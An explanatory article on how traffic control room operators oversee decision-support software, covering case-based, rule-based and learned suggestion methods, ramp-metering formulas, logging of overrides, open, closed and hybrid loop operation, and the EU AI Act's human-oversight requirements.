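# Human oversight of automated road traffic decisions: accepting, modifying and rejecting suggested actions

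## Traffic control rooms and the actions that software suggests

A road traffic control room is where a road authority watches the traffic on its network and manages it by setting signals, signs and speed limits and by sending out crews. The person at the desk who can do these things is the operator. Some control rooms also have a decision-support system, which is software that assesses the traffic and suggests actions to the operator, such as a lower speed limit, a diversion or a message on a roadside sign. The operator then accepts, modifies or rejects the suggestion.

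The government company National Highways runs seven regional control rooms for England's motorways and major A-roads, day and night, all year. According to the company's page *Customer service and operations*, its operators monitor traffic, set signals for incidents, roadworks and congestion, take calls from the public, talk to the police, fire, ambulance and vehicle recovery services, and send traffic officers to incidents.

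### What an operator can see and change

Much of the information comes from loop detectors, coils of wire under the road surface that detect vehicles above them. A loop measures flow (how many vehicles pass in a given time) and occupancy (the share of that time during which a vehicle is over the loop). When traffic is moving freely, the two rise together. Past a critical occupancy, flow falls while occupancy keeps rising, and software can use that change to tell a jam from a busy road that is still moving. The local news site KentOnline reported that most of the roads watched by one English control centre have loops that are part of a system called MIDAS, which detects slow traffic and alerts staff.

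Operators can't tell from a loop detector why traffic has slowed, so they turn to cameras and to people. *Highway Network Operations*, a reference page from PIARC, the World Road Association, lists other sources, including patrol crews, mobile phone calls, emergency telephones, social media and position data from moving vehicles. After a tour of the Wakefield control room, CIHT (2025), a British professional body for highways and transport, noted that operators there still answer the roadside SOS phones.

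According to the same PIARC page, a control room can respond to everyday congestion by running signals on the entry ramps, varying the speed limit or opening an extra lane. After a crash, it can close lanes, lower the limit, and use message signs, radio and websites to warn drivers of the queue ahead and encourage them to take another road.

A simple breakdown leaves a control room operator little to decide. A reporter for the motoring magazine Auto Express watched one such case on the M25, London's orbital motorway, where a van had broken down and was partly blocking lane one on a stretch with no hard shoulder. The control room closed the lane on the overhead signals, cut the limit to 40 mph and sent a crew. The magazine's article, *What do Highways England Traffic Officers do all day*, reports that the van was removed nine minutes after it was first seen.

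Ramp metering requires more judgement, because whoever sets the metering rate must weigh delay on the motorway against delay on nearby streets. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines ramp meters as traffic signals on motorway entry ramps that control how often vehicles may enter. The rate is set in vehicles per hour. A lower rate keeps the motorway flowing and makes merging smoother, but it creates a queue on the ramp. According to a guide from the US National Cooperative Highway Research Program (NCHRP), metering generally shortens travel times, even with the wait on the ramp included. Ramps have limited space, however, and the US *Freeway Management & Operations Handbook* warns that queues can spill back onto surface streets. It also describes changing the rate during an incident to hold traffic back upstream of the blockage.

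### Why unusual congestion is hard for a person

An operator can manage one ramp, but an incident or sudden bad weather can cause a jam that no single ramp meter or sign can clear. The operator then has to redirect traffic across a larger part of the network. *A Fuzzy Decision Support System for Traffic Control Centers* (2001), by Hegyi, De Schutter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch transport ministry, describes this problem. The operator has to judge how bad the situation is, predict how the jam will develop and choose a combination of measures, which takes expert knowledge that people often acquire only through long training. Hegyi and colleagues wrote that, as a result, operators' approaches were in general "neither structured nor uniform".

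Two years later Hoogendoorn, De Schutter and Schuurman (2003), in *Decision Support in Dynamic Traffic Management*, broke the job into five tasks:

- checking that the equipment works;
- watching the network and diagnosing problems;
- devising, choosing and deploying a set of measures;
- following up whether the measures help;
- informing other control rooms and services.

In their account, diagnosis, prediction and the choice of measures are the hard parts. Operators receive more data than they can easily interpret and have little insight into how a network behaves in unusual conditions. The measures also interact. For instance, a diversion message may send drivers towards a ramp where a meter is holding cars back.

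This account is plausible, but it comes from people arguing for their own system, and they cite no study of operators at work. Varied methods are not necessarily bad. British researchers made a related complaint that controllers who intervene manually in city traffic act on individual experience, and that generally nobody measures the effect. If so, nobody could know how good the operators' unstructured decisions were.

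### How the software picks an action

Official specifications describe what a decision-support system does in similar terms, whatever the technology. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *TMC Traffic Management Decision Support Functional Area* requires the software to show staff current and forecast conditions, identify possible courses of action, compare their impact and make recommendations to the operator. The recommendations may include signal timings, sign messages, lane controls, metering strategies and ready-made response plans (sets of coordinated actions for an incident). Designers have found several ways to compare the impact of possible actions.

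**Stored cases and fuzzy rules.** The Delft system of 2001 keeps a library of cases. Each case records a traffic situation, a set of measures and the predicted results, such as queue lengths, travel times and fuel use. The operator can set how much each result counts, and the weighted sum gives the case a single score, J. When a new situation arises, the software rates its similarity to each stored case on a scale from 0 to 1. (This is the "fuzzy" part: a situation can match a case to a degree.) It then takes the K most similar cases that used a given set of measures C, and estimates how C would perform now as a weighted average of their scores:

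$$\hat{J}(C) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i J_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i}$$

Here s is the similarity of a case and J is its score. Suppose the score is total travel time, and two stored cases used the same lane closure. One has a similarity of 0.75 and a score of 400 vehicle-hours, and the other has a similarity of 0.25 and a score of 600 vehicle-hours. The estimate is 450 vehicle-hours. The software repeats this calculation for every permitted combination of measures and shows the operator a short ranked list. The most promising entries can then go on to a detailed simulation.

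Hegyi and colleagues built a small prototype for a motorway near Amsterdam that splits into two branches, the A9 and the A22, which later rejoin. The prototype had three possible measures (closing either of two lanes, or displaying a message about queues) and a library of ten simulated cases, which was only enough to test technical feasibility. Beside the ranked list, the operator saw a figure labelled "reliability". This figure measured how similar the current situation was to the closest stored case, not how often the suggestions were right.

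A library of this kind quickly becomes too large to store. Hoogendoorn and colleagues considered a modest network of 25 road links, with three levels of density on each link, three levels of demand at each of eight entry points, ten sets of measures, and an incident or none on each link. Storing every combination would take 1.86 × 10²⁴ cases, and allowing only one incident at a time would still leave more than 10¹⁸. They instead divided the network into small subnetworks, each with its own library, and repeated the predictions until the flows between neighbouring subnetworks agreed. The results were comparable to those of the simulation model that had supplied the cases, but this comparison does not show how well either method predicts traffic on a real road.

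The UK's FREEFLOW project used historical records instead of simulated cases. *Intelligent Decision Support for Traffic Management* (Krishnan, Hodge and colleagues, 2010) describes software that checks the loop data every 5 or 15 minutes. If it finds a problem that matches a predefined rule, it looks up the prescribed response. Otherwise it searches the archive for past periods with a similar pattern of congestion, retrieves what the operators did at the time, and calculates how much a performance index then improved on its usual profile for that day of the week. It suggests the intervention that was followed by the largest improvement.

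The early tests covered the first steps of this chain. On six highway detectors, the software missed 15 of the 99 congested readings the researchers had counted, and it raised two false alarms in about 9,000 observations. To test the matching step, the researchers took five serious congestion events at Hyde Park Corner in London and retrieved the five most similar past periods for each. Across 32 detectors this gave 800 comparisons, and in 43 of them the road was congested in one period but not the other. The software could therefore find similar jams, but it is harder to tell whether the suggested interventions would have helped, because an operator's action looks effective if the jam was about to clear anyway. The method is also limited to actions that some operator has already tried.

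In the United States, decision support developed around corridors, each made up of a motorway and the parallel roads and transit lines that can take some of its traffic. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) describes a popular first phase in which experienced operators write the response plans, with agencies automating more of the process later. In more complete systems, such as those in Dallas and San Diego, rules narrow down the plans and a traffic simulation running on current data predicts their effects.

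Simulation of this kind is slow and expensive. In *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, Castro and Barbour (2025) say that it takes minutes to respond, while the learned system that the Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) has installed on Interstate 24 near Nashville takes seconds. They add that each simulated corridor needs a detailed model, which engineers must keep up to date. Their evaluation compared the Tennessee corridor with the same corridor before it had any decision support, so it did not directly compare the two approaches.

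The Tennessee system started in September 2023 with rules that the project team had written. From March 2024 it combined those rules with what it had learned from data. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning…* (2025) describes one component, which sets speed limits along 17 miles of the road. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. The software posts those limits itself but recommends other actions, such as new signal timings, to the staff.

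TDOT (2023) told a conference that hundreds of new roadside devices had made the operators' job harder, and that the system would suggest plans for their approval and also learn from their edits. In such a system, an operator's corrections and mistakes could affect later suggestions as well as the action on the road that day.

Language models are the newest tools for suggesting traffic control actions. *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway* (2025) compares a language model working alone with one paired with a mathematical optimiser. It favours the pair and identifies better reliability as a key goal for the language model alone. A review from June 2026, *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations*, lists appropriate operator reliance among the things researchers still need to test, and recommends that agencies define in advance who is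 responsible for approval. When 20 transport agencies and partner organisations met in Sacramento in May 2026, their discussion had moved from whether to use AI to how to fund, govern and staff it, according to NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* (2026).

### Accept, modify or reject

Suppose a crash blocks two lanes of a motorway at 3:10 on a weekday afternoon. The software suggests a response plan that uses signs to send drivers off at the next exit and gives them longer green lights on the parallel road through town. That road runs past a primary school where the children come out at 3:15.

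If the operator accepts the plan, it goes ahead unchanged. To modify it, the operator might keep the diversion but move it to a later exit, or delay it by half an hour. Rejecting it means leaving traffic on its current route or doing something else. Modifying and rejecting are both overrides, and so is replacing an action that the software has already taken.

In term time, the operator's override seems right, because the operator knows about the school and the software may not. In the first week of the summer holidays, however, the street is empty, and an operator who overrides out of habit lengthens the motorway queue for no benefit and adds to the risk of further crashes. The verdict also depends on which outcomes are counted, since by travel time alone even the term-time override could look like an error.

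Before it had any results, the Tennessee project already aimed for operators to accept most of the software's suggestions unchanged. Castro and Barbour list low percentages of modified and ignored suggestions among its goals, and they write that the system must "get the operator to do it". Their evidence that it succeeded is a survey of four staff members, who reported that the software routinely suggested what they would have expected. The survey shows that the staff and the software tended to agree, but not whether they were right. It also doesn't show whether traffic gets better or worse when they disagree and the operator overrides the software.

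## How a suggestion is made and what accept, modify and reject do

The effect of an override depends on how the software produced the suggestion and what happens to the operator's answer. SPEEDD, a three-year EU research project that began in February 2014, is a useful example because its team published almost every step of this process. The team built the system for the Grenoble South Ring, a motorway in south-eastern France, and worked with a stretch of about 12 km. *An Integrated and Scalable Platform for Proactive Event-Driven Traffic Management* (Kibangou, Artikis and colleagues, 2017) describes the result.

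SPEEDD never controlled real traffic. Fournier, Kofman and colleagues explain in *Extending Event-Driven Architecture for Proactive Systems* that connecting the prototype to live equipment was outside the project's scope. The prototype sent its actions to a simulator that the team had calibrated with South Ring data.

### From a sensor reading to a forecast

The South Ring has 130 magnetic sensors under the road surface, grouped at 19 points. Every 15 seconds they report how many vehicles passed, their average speed and the occupancy. A report arrives less than six seconds after a sensor sends it, according to *User requirements and scenario definition* (Canudas de Wit, Bellicot and colleagues, 2014). Some reports are missing because the wireless link lost a packet or a sensor broke down. A broken sensor can leave a gap of weeks.

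The software checks these readings against a set of rules. It declares congestion at a location when density (vehicles per kilometre) is above one threshold and speed is below another in at least 15 readings within five minutes. A single sensor produces 20 readings in that time, so three-quarters of them must meet both conditions.

The rule for predicted congestion is less demanding, requiring at least five readings that show density rising. The count ends once congestion has set in or cleared. A forecast can therefore appear after little more than a minute of steadily increasing density.

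Each forecast has a certainty value between 0 and 1. The software calculates it from the number of readings that fit the pattern, using an S-shaped function, so a longer build-up gives a value closer to 1. Kibangou and colleagues don't report checking these values against outcomes, for example by counting whether congestion followed about 70% of the forecasts with a certainty of 0.7. Such a check matters because the next part of the system treats the certainty as a probability.

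The forecasts were tested as a whole in 20 simulations, and only those with a certainty above 0.6 were counted. Average precision was 91%, so about 9% of warnings were false alarms. Average recall was 75%, so a quarter of the jams came without a warning. The warnings appeared three to four minutes before traffic met the congestion rule.

These figures are good for such a simple rule, but the test conditions favoured it. The traffic was simulated, and the expert who supplied the congestion rule had also identified the jams in the simulations. The jams that the rule missed were those in which speed and density had changed abruptly rather than gradually. A crash could plausibly cause such a change. If crashes often do, operators would get the least warning of the jams that are hardest to manage by routine.

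The 91% describes the forecasts, not the suggestions based on them. A correct forecast can still lead to a poor suggestion, depending on how the software uses it.

### From a forecast to a metering rate

For a single ramp, SPEEDD uses an established feedback rule called ALINEA. It aims to keep the motorway near its critical density, the density at which the road carries the most traffic:

$$\tilde{r}(t) = \hat{r}(t-1) + K\,(\rho^{c} - \rho(t))$$

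Here $\tilde{r}(t)$ is the new metering rate, $\hat{r}(t-1)$ is the flow that actually entered from the ramp in the last interval, $\rho^{c}$ is the critical density and $\rho(t)$ is the measured density. The gain, K, sets how strongly the rate reacts to the difference between the two densities.

Suppose 900 vehicles an hour have been entering, the gain is 40, the critical density is 30 vehicles per kilometre and the measured density is 34. The new rate is 900 + 40 × (30 − 34), or 740 vehicles an hour. If the density had been 28, the rate would have risen to 980.

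The software then checks the result against a lower and an upper limit:

$$\max\left\{r_{\min},\ \frac{q - q_{\max}}{\Delta t} + d\right\} \le r \le \min\left\{r_{\max},\ \frac{q - q^{*}}{\Delta t} + d\right\}$$

In this formula, q is the number of cars waiting on the ramp, $q_{\max}$ is the number the ramp can hold, d is the predicted flow of new arrivals and Δt is the length of the interval. The upper limit includes $r_{\max}$, the most the ramp can release, and $q^{*}$, the software's target for the number of cars waiting.

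The lower limit includes $r_{\min}$, a minimum rate that the operator can set so that drivers don't wait too long. The limit's other term stops the queue from spilling into nearby streets. For example, a ramp might have room for 50 cars, 900 arrivals an hour and an interval of one minute. With 45 cars waiting, at least 600 an hour must enter to keep the queue within the ramp, so the software leaves the rate at 740. With 49 waiting, at least 840 must enter, so the software raises the rate to 840 without any action by the operator.

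If 45 cars are waiting and the operator sets a minimum of 800, the rate rises from 740 to 800, and one more car a minute joins a motorway that is already too dense. The operator has modified the suggestion by narrowing the range in which the software can choose a rate.

The change also carries over into the next interval, because the formula starts from the flow that actually entered. If that flow was 800 and the density is still 34, the formula now gives 640, and the minimum raises the rate to 800 again. The operator's setting now adds 160 vehicles an hour instead of 60, although nobody has changed it. A minimum set to clear a queue that was blocking a side street may do harm once the queue has gone.

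### Holding cars on another ramp

A ramp close to a bottleneck soon fills up. SPEEDD can then have cars held back at the next ramp upstream so that the two ramps are equally full. If the expected jam would not have formed even without this measure, those drivers have waited unnecessarily.

The software weighs the two possibilities with a simple test. It holds the cars if

$$P \cdot S > (1 - P) \cdot W$$

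where P is the forecast's certainty, S is the time that drivers on the motorway save if a jam was coming, and W is the time that drivers on the upstream ramp waste if it was not.

Kibangou and colleagues derive an upper limit for W from the size of the ramps. Suppose each ramp holds 50 cars and the forecast covers the next four minutes. If holding cars on the upstream ramp turns out to be unnecessary, all the waiting cars would have fitted on the downstream ramp, so there are at most 50 of them. Half of them are on the upstream ramp, so at most 25 cars wait there for four minutes and lose 100 vehicle-minutes in total.

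The saving, S, is harder to estimate. It depends on how long the extra space delays the jam, how much flow the bottleneck loses once it is jammed and how long such a jam usually lasts. The last two figures have to come from past data. Suppose that S comes to 150 vehicle-minutes:

- At a certainty of 0.6, the expected saving is 90 vehicle-minutes and the expected waste is 40, so the software holds the cars.
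- At a certainty of 0.3, the saving is 45 and the waste is 70, so it waits for a stronger forecast.

The break-even point is a certainty of 0.4. If jams follow only three in ten of the forecasts that the software rates at 0.6, it will hold cars even though the true probability of a jam, 0.3, is too low to pass its own test. An operator who has learned from experience that such forecasts are often wrong would then be right to reject the suggestion.

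The software also requests help when it has already detected congestion, or when the queue on the downstream ramp passes a set share of its capacity.

An operator's minimum rate can conflict with the software's queue target. Suppose 10 cars are waiting on the upstream ramp and the target is 20. With 900 arrivals an hour and a one-minute interval, the ramp may release no more than 300 cars an hour. If the operator has set a minimum of 800 there, no rate satisfies both limits, and Kibangou and colleagues don't explain which takes priority. If the minimum does, the operator has protected local drivers but worsened a bottleneck that may be several kilometres away and on another part of the screen.

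Operators also have little time to check a suggestion. Holding back cars upstream helps the bottleneck only once the resulting gap in traffic gets there, and the gap moves no faster than the cars. At the South Ring's usual limit of 90 km/h, a warning of three to four minutes gives time to use ramps up to 4.5 to 6 km away. Each minute an operator spends checking the suggestion reduces that distance by 1.5 km. In simulations, coordinated metering saved more travel time than metering each ramp separately, but those simulations did not include the delay from an operator's check.

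### What the operator sees

The SPEEDD dashboard has three main areas. A list in the top right shows detected and forecast events in chronological order. A map of the South Ring on the left uses colours to show how congested each segment is, and bars beside each ramp to show the traffic passing through it and the congestion next to it. The bottom right shows camera images, which the operator can use to look for the cause of a jam.

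Some events do not need to appear in the list. If ramp metering handles an event automatically, the only visible sign may be a change in the bars beside the ramp. For other events, the operator takes an action, such as displaying a message warning drivers to slow down, and records it in the list.

The team reached this design by adding and removing features. *What You See Is What You Do*, by Morar, Baber and colleagues, describes an early screen with an "explain" button, which asked the system to explain a setting, and a "challenge" button, which let the operator query a decision and then reset its parameters. Visits to the Grenoble control room had suggested that operators would want an explanation and the chance to choose something else.

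The later *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018) records 35 design changes, over which the operator's role in ramp metering shrank. The team added a window for suggested actions but removed it in the next version, reasoning that the software was producing metering rates to apply, not advice for the operator. In that version, operators also lost the ability to enter an exact rate and could only set bounds. The team then moved the bounds from the main screen to a pop-up window because it did not expect operators to correct the computer constantly.

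The team also removed exact figures for metering rates, occupancy and speed from the screen, because operators said they rarely needed them and cared more about the state of each ramp. This is reasonable for monitoring but may make suggestions harder to modify well, since an operator who sees only a coloured bar may not know whether a minimum of 800 is a small or large correction.

SPEEDD's architecture still included accepting, modifying and rejecting individual suggestions after the window for suggested actions was gone. In practice, operators came to control ramp metering mostly by setting limits in advance.

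### What happens to the answer

The parts of SPEEDD communicate by posting messages to a shared channel. The decision module posts each suggestion under the heading "speedd-actions", and the dashboard receives it. When the operator answers, the dashboard posts the resulting action under "speedd-actions-confirmed". The program that changes metering rates and speed limits in the simulator responds only to messages under this second heading.

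If the operator accepts a suggestion, the same action appears under the second heading. If the operator modifies it, the action appears there with new parameters. If the operator rejects it, they can post a different action or none.

This arrangement makes it easy to hold back a suggestion until someone approves it. It also means that ignoring a suggestion has the same effect on traffic as rejecting it. Fournier and colleagues describe no time limit for an answer, although a forecast that gives four minutes' warning is of little use once that time has passed.

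The records may not separate the two cases either. Both SPEEDD papers describe the new message that follows when an action is to go ahead, but not what record a plain rejection leaves. If it leaves none, a researcher reading the log later can't tell an operator who judged a suggestion to be wrong from one who didn't respond because they were on the phone.

### What each kind of answer leaves in the log

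Control rooms offer operators different ways to answer, and the choice affects what anyone can learn from the log afterwards.

| Choice on the screen | What the log can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Whether the operator agreed | What the operator would have preferred |
| Edit a parameter | The direction and size of the change, such as 740 to 800 | Why the operator changed it |
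| Pick from a ranked list | Which option the operator preferred, and its rank | Whether a better action was missing from the list |
| Enter another action | An action that the software had not proposed | What was wrong with the suggestion |
| Give a reason | The operator's explanation | Whether the explanation was correct |

A yes-or-no log is enough to calculate the match, the share of cases in which the operator's answer is the same as the software's suggestion. Morar uses this figure to measure how much people rely on the software. Like the Tennessee staff survey, it measures agreement, not whether the suggestions were right.

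Edited parameters provide more information, but they are easy to miscount. A minimum rate that an operator enters once and leaves in force for half an hour can change 30 one-minute metering decisions. This could be recorded as one override or 30, depending on whether entries or affected rates are counted.

With a ranked list, as in the Delft prototype, the log needs to include the whole list the operator saw. Otherwise nobody can later tell which suggestions the operator turned down.

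The existing software in Grenoble gave operators a prompt and a fixed menu of possible responses linked to the type of incident. Operators either accepted the prompt or selected another option. They could not write new sign messages themselves because the relevant agencies had to approve them first. A log from such a system may therefore show the best option on the menu rather than the action the operator would have preferred.

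Iteris' *Manage Incident Response Planning and Traffic Management Decision Support*, a specification for traffic management centres, requires that operators be able to view, modify or override a predetermined response. If the software has no response for an incident, it sends the details to staff so that they can add one to the store.

Asking for a reason is the most informative option, but it gives the operator some extra work. *Ramp Meters*, a user guide to the US traffic-management software IRIS, describes one way to keep that work small. An operator can lock a ramp meter on or off by picking a reason from a short menu. If the meter is locked on, the operator can then adjust its rate with buttons marked "Shrink" and "Grow". A lock for an incident expires after 30 minutes and one for testing after five, which limits the harm from a forgotten override. Locks that turn a meter off, such as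 those for maintenance or construction, stay until someone removes them.

The menu is limited as evidence, though, because it has no option for saying that the software chose a bad rate. Most of its reasons concern the condition of the equipment or work on the road. An operator who thought the rate was bad during a crash would probably pick "incident", and the log would look the same as if the software had only lacked information about the crash.

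Better records would also help software meant to learn from operators' edits, such as the Tennessee system. Morar and colleagues intended overrides to "inform (train) automation", and the Iteris specification includes the log of past responses among the data used for new recommendations. If the log records what an operator did but not why, software that learns from it may repeat an override when the reason for it no longer applies.

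Incomplete records can make it much harder to learn accurate rules, as SPEEDD found when it tried to learn rules for recognising congestion. The team used a month of sensor data from the South Ring and traffic controllers' notes on when the road was congested, but the notes covered few of the jams. The learned rules scored 0.64 on a scale that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, and rules written by hand scored 0.59. On simulated data with complete labels, both scored about 0.89. Kibangou and colleagues attribute the low scores on real data mainly to the missing notes, though simulated traffic may also be easier to classify.

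## Open, closed and hybrid loop operation

SPEEDD's design allows a suggested action either to wait for an operator or to go straight to the road equipment. Kibangou and colleagues write that the architecture can run in an open, closed or hybrid loop, but they don't define the three modes. The definitions below are based on how the architecture works, specifically who releases an action to the equipment and where the measured effect goes afterwards.

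In open loop operation, the operator must approve every action the software suggests. The signals and signs stay as they are until the operator responds. Sensors then measure the effect, and the software uses the measurements for its next suggestion, which also needs approval.

In closed loop operation, the software sends each action straight to the equipment and uses the measured effect to calculate the next one. In SPEEDD, this would mean posting the software's actions under the "confirmed" heading without waiting for the dashboard.

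Hybrid operation mixes the two. Some actions run automatically while others wait for an operator, or the operator sets limits and the software acts within them. SPEEDD ended up doing both. Its ramp metering ran automatically above a minimum rate that the operator could set, while the operator still decided on sign messages.

### Other meanings of "open loop"

Traffic engineers use these terms differently. PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control*, a reference page on city signals, uses "open-loop control" for lights that follow a fixed timetable. Engineers work out the signal plans from past traffic counts, and a computer runs them by time of day and day of the week, regardless of current traffic. In closed-loop control, detectors report current traffic to the computer, which then picks a stored plan or calculates a new one.

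In control engineering, a loop is closed if measurements influence the action, whether or not a person approves it. A control engineer could call SPEEDD closed loop even with an operator approving every metering rate, because the sensor readings still determine the rate. A fixed timetable changes the lights all day without anyone's approval, so it isn't open loop in the sense used here.

Kibangou and colleagues use the terms in a further sense in their own simulations. The label "ol", evidently for open loop, refers to a road with no ramp metering, and "cl" refers to a road where the software meters each ramp separately. Over five simulated weeks, total time spent (the sum of all vehicles' travel times, including queues) was 9.9% lower with metering. Neither simulation included an operator, so the figure measures only the benefit of metering over no metering. It does not show whether automatic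 control performs better than control with an operator's approval.

### One jam in three modes

Suppose that at 5:00 pm the software forecasts that a jam will form at a bottleneck at 5:04, and the best response is to hold cars at a ramp 3 km upstream. At 90 km/h, the resulting gap in traffic takes two minutes to reach the bottleneck, so the ramp has to start holding cars by 5:02.

**Open loop.** The suggestion appears at 5:00. The operator is on the phone, notices it after 40 seconds and spends another 30 checking the cameras. If the operator accepts it at 5:01:10, the gap reaches the bottleneck 50 seconds before the jam is due. If the call delays acceptance until 5:02:30, the gap arrives half a minute late and does much less good. If nobody answers, the ramp meter stays as it was, and the jam forms unless the forecast was wrong.

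**Closed loop.** The ramp starts holding cars at 5:00, and the gap arrives two minutes before the jam is due. The operator does nothing and may notice only that a bar on the map has changed. The software can then use new measurements to correct the action, for instance by raising the metering rate again if density falls below the critical value. It can correct only for what it measures, so it won't raise the rate for an ambulance stuck in the ramp queue. If a faulty sensor keeps reporting too high a density, the software will keep restricting the ramp until the ramp is full or someone steps in.

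In a hybrid loop, the software might meter the ramp at the bottleneck automatically but need an operator's approval to hold cars at a ramp upstream. At 5:00, it lowers the rate at the nearby ramp and requests approval for the upstream one. If nobody answers, the nearby ramp fills up. The software then raises the rate to keep the queue off local streets, and the jam forms anyway, though probably later than it would have without metering.

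An operator's workload depends on the number of decisions as well as the time each one takes. Kibangou and colleagues simulated five metered ramps. If the software set a new rate for each ramp every minute, an operator in open loop operation would receive 300 suggestions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Spending ten seconds on each would take 50 minutes of every hour. Manual approval is therefore hardly realistic for individual metering rates, but it is for response plans, which come up far less often.

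### Ways to combine automatic action with approval

A designer who wants only some actions to need an operator's approval has to decide which ones. One option is to automate the actions that could do little harm and leave the rest to the operator. SPEEDD did something like this with ramp metering, and the Tennessee system does it with speed limits. Speed limits on a busy interstate aren't obviously low-stakes, so Tennessee's choice may have more to do with how often the limits change. Ramp metering can also seem low-stakes if only the motorway is considered, but the ramp queue can block a side street. San Diego's corridor system lets its users choose whether response plans run automatically or wait for approval.

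The operator can also set limits in advance, as with SPEEDD's minimum metering rate. Similarly, the specification from Iteris lets staff set parameters that control what the software recommends. With limits on automatic action, the operator decides before the event, so nobody needs to respond when it happens. However, a limit can remain in force after it is no longer needed, as when an operator forgets a minimum rate.

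**Automatic after a time limit.** Here the software announces an action and gives the operator some time to accept, modify or reject it. If no answer comes, the action goes ahead. SPEEDD's designers describe no such timer, but the project's figures show how short one would have to be:

$$T_{\max} = w - \frac{d}{v}$$

In this formula, w is the warning time, d is the distance from the ramp to the bottleneck and v is the speed of traffic. With four minutes' warning and a ramp 3 km away, the operator can have up to two minutes. With three minutes' warning, that falls to one minute. If the ramp is 4.5 km away and the warning is three minutes, the operator has no time left, and the software has to act at once or the gap will arrive late.

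When a time limit expires, the system carries out any suggestion the operator hasn't answered, so the value of the limit depends on how often those suggestions are right. In the earlier example, holding cars upstream saves 150 vehicle-minutes if a jam is coming and wastes 100 if it isn't. If 70% of the unanswered suggestions are right, carrying them out saves an average of 75 vehicle-minutes each (0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100). If only 30% are right, it wastes an average of 25.

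The average over all suggestions could be a poor guide to this percentage, because operators are probably most likely to miss a suggestion when they are busy with a crash. The software may be less reliable then too, judging by the jams that SPEEDD missed. The log should also record an expired timer separately from an acceptance. Otherwise, if nobody has time to look at the suggestions for an hour, the log will show them all as accepted.

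In an **automatic unless vetoed** design, the software acts at once and the operator can cancel the action afterwards. This loses no warning time, but the operator has to notice the action to veto it, and some actions are hard to undo. An operator can correct a bad metering rate within a minute. Taking down a diversion message is just as quick, but it won't bring back drivers who have already left the motorway.

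A veto also has to last, because software that recalculates every minute can restore a cancelled action a minute later. The locks in the IRIS software, some of which expire, are one way to prevent this.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation often describe the person's position instead of the path of the action. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines three positions. A person is in the loop if no action happens without their approval. A person is on the loop if they receive updates and give guidance while the system acts independently. A person is out of the loop if the system acts by itself, perhaps after initial instructions.

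These terms are easy to confuse with the names of the modes, because open loop operation puts the operator in the loop. Closed loop operation puts the operator on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anyone is watching and able to step in.

| Mode | If nobody answers | Operator's position |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Nothing changes on the road | In the loop |
| Hybrid, low-stakes actions automatic | Those actions run and the others wait | On the loop for some actions, in it for others |
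| Hybrid, automatic within limits | The software acts within the last limits set | On the loop |
| Hybrid, automatic after a time limit | The action goes ahead at the deadline | In the loop until the deadline, then on it |
| Hybrid, automatic unless vetoed | The action continues | On the loop |
| Closed loop | The action continues | On the loop if someone can step in, otherwise out of it |

Hobbs and Li say that for a person to be in the loop, actions must come slowly enough for them to know the state of the system and evaluate the recommendation. Traffic control doesn't always meet this condition. They consider being in the loop more suitable for separate decisions with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory, and recommend being on the loop where human decisions may be too slow. An operator with one minute to judge a request from a distant ramp can approve it, but may not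 have time to evaluate it properly. By this standard, operators should be on the loop for metering and in the loop for most response plans.

### The objection to the word "loop"

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to this whole vocabulary. They argue that a loop is a path that returns to where it started. In a remotely operated robot, the sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, and a person can be part of that circuit. Decision systems generally have no such return path, because their information comes from many sources and the outcome doesn't routinely go back to each of them.

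They also think the phrase confuses being informed with being in control. Someone whose colleagues keep them "in the loop" receives information and usually doesn't need to act, whereas a control loop exists to produce action.

This vagueness can be convenient for anyone promoting a system. "Human in the loop" sounds safe but doesn't specify what the human does, and Wilson and colleagues call misuse of the phrase "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They also point out that it can have legal consequences. Some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so people may lose those protections when an organisation adds a human to the process, however little that human does.

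Ramp metering fits the loop metaphor better than the systems Wilson and colleagues criticise. Sensors measure density, the software sets a rate, the meter changes the flow of cars, and the same sensors measure the result. This is very close to the robot circuit that Wilson and colleagues accept as a real loop. A diversion fits less well, because motorway sensors detect that cars have left but not the queue they then join in town.

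The more practical part of the objection still applies to both, which is that an operator can be in the loop without being able to do anything useful. "Human in the loop" would have described SPEEDD's architecture equally well before and after its designers removed the window for suggested actions. Wilson and colleagues would rather ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. They also ask whether the machine acts unless someone halts it (a veto) or needs a positive instruction (open loop operation). Those questions are more useful than the label to anyone buying or evaluating such a system.

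Wilson and colleagues do accept the word for systems that keep learning from human feedback, but they say that this learning isn't oversight and that such systems are far from deployment in consequential settings. Tennessee may already be an exception, since TDOT planned for its system to learn from operators' edits.

### What the rules require

The Iteris specification is part of the US reference architecture for traffic systems, a template that agencies use to plan what their systems should do. It requires that the operator be able to view, modify or override a stored response, but doesn't specify whether the operator must approve a response before it takes effect, how long they have to answer or what happens if they don't. Both an open loop and an automatic system with a usable veto would satisfy this requirement. The Ohio Department of Transportation's version comes closer to describing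 an open loop, because its software recommends courses of action to the operator.

The European Union's AI Act is more demanding, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking.

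Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Traffic software running in a closed loop could therefore comply if a competent operator supervises it (a person "on the loop") and has a working stop button.

Annex III of the Act lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Article 14 or Annex III, but it changed the definition of a safety component. Software is now a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or convenience is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Ramp metering meant only to save time could therefore still be high-risk if its failure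 would endanger health and safety.

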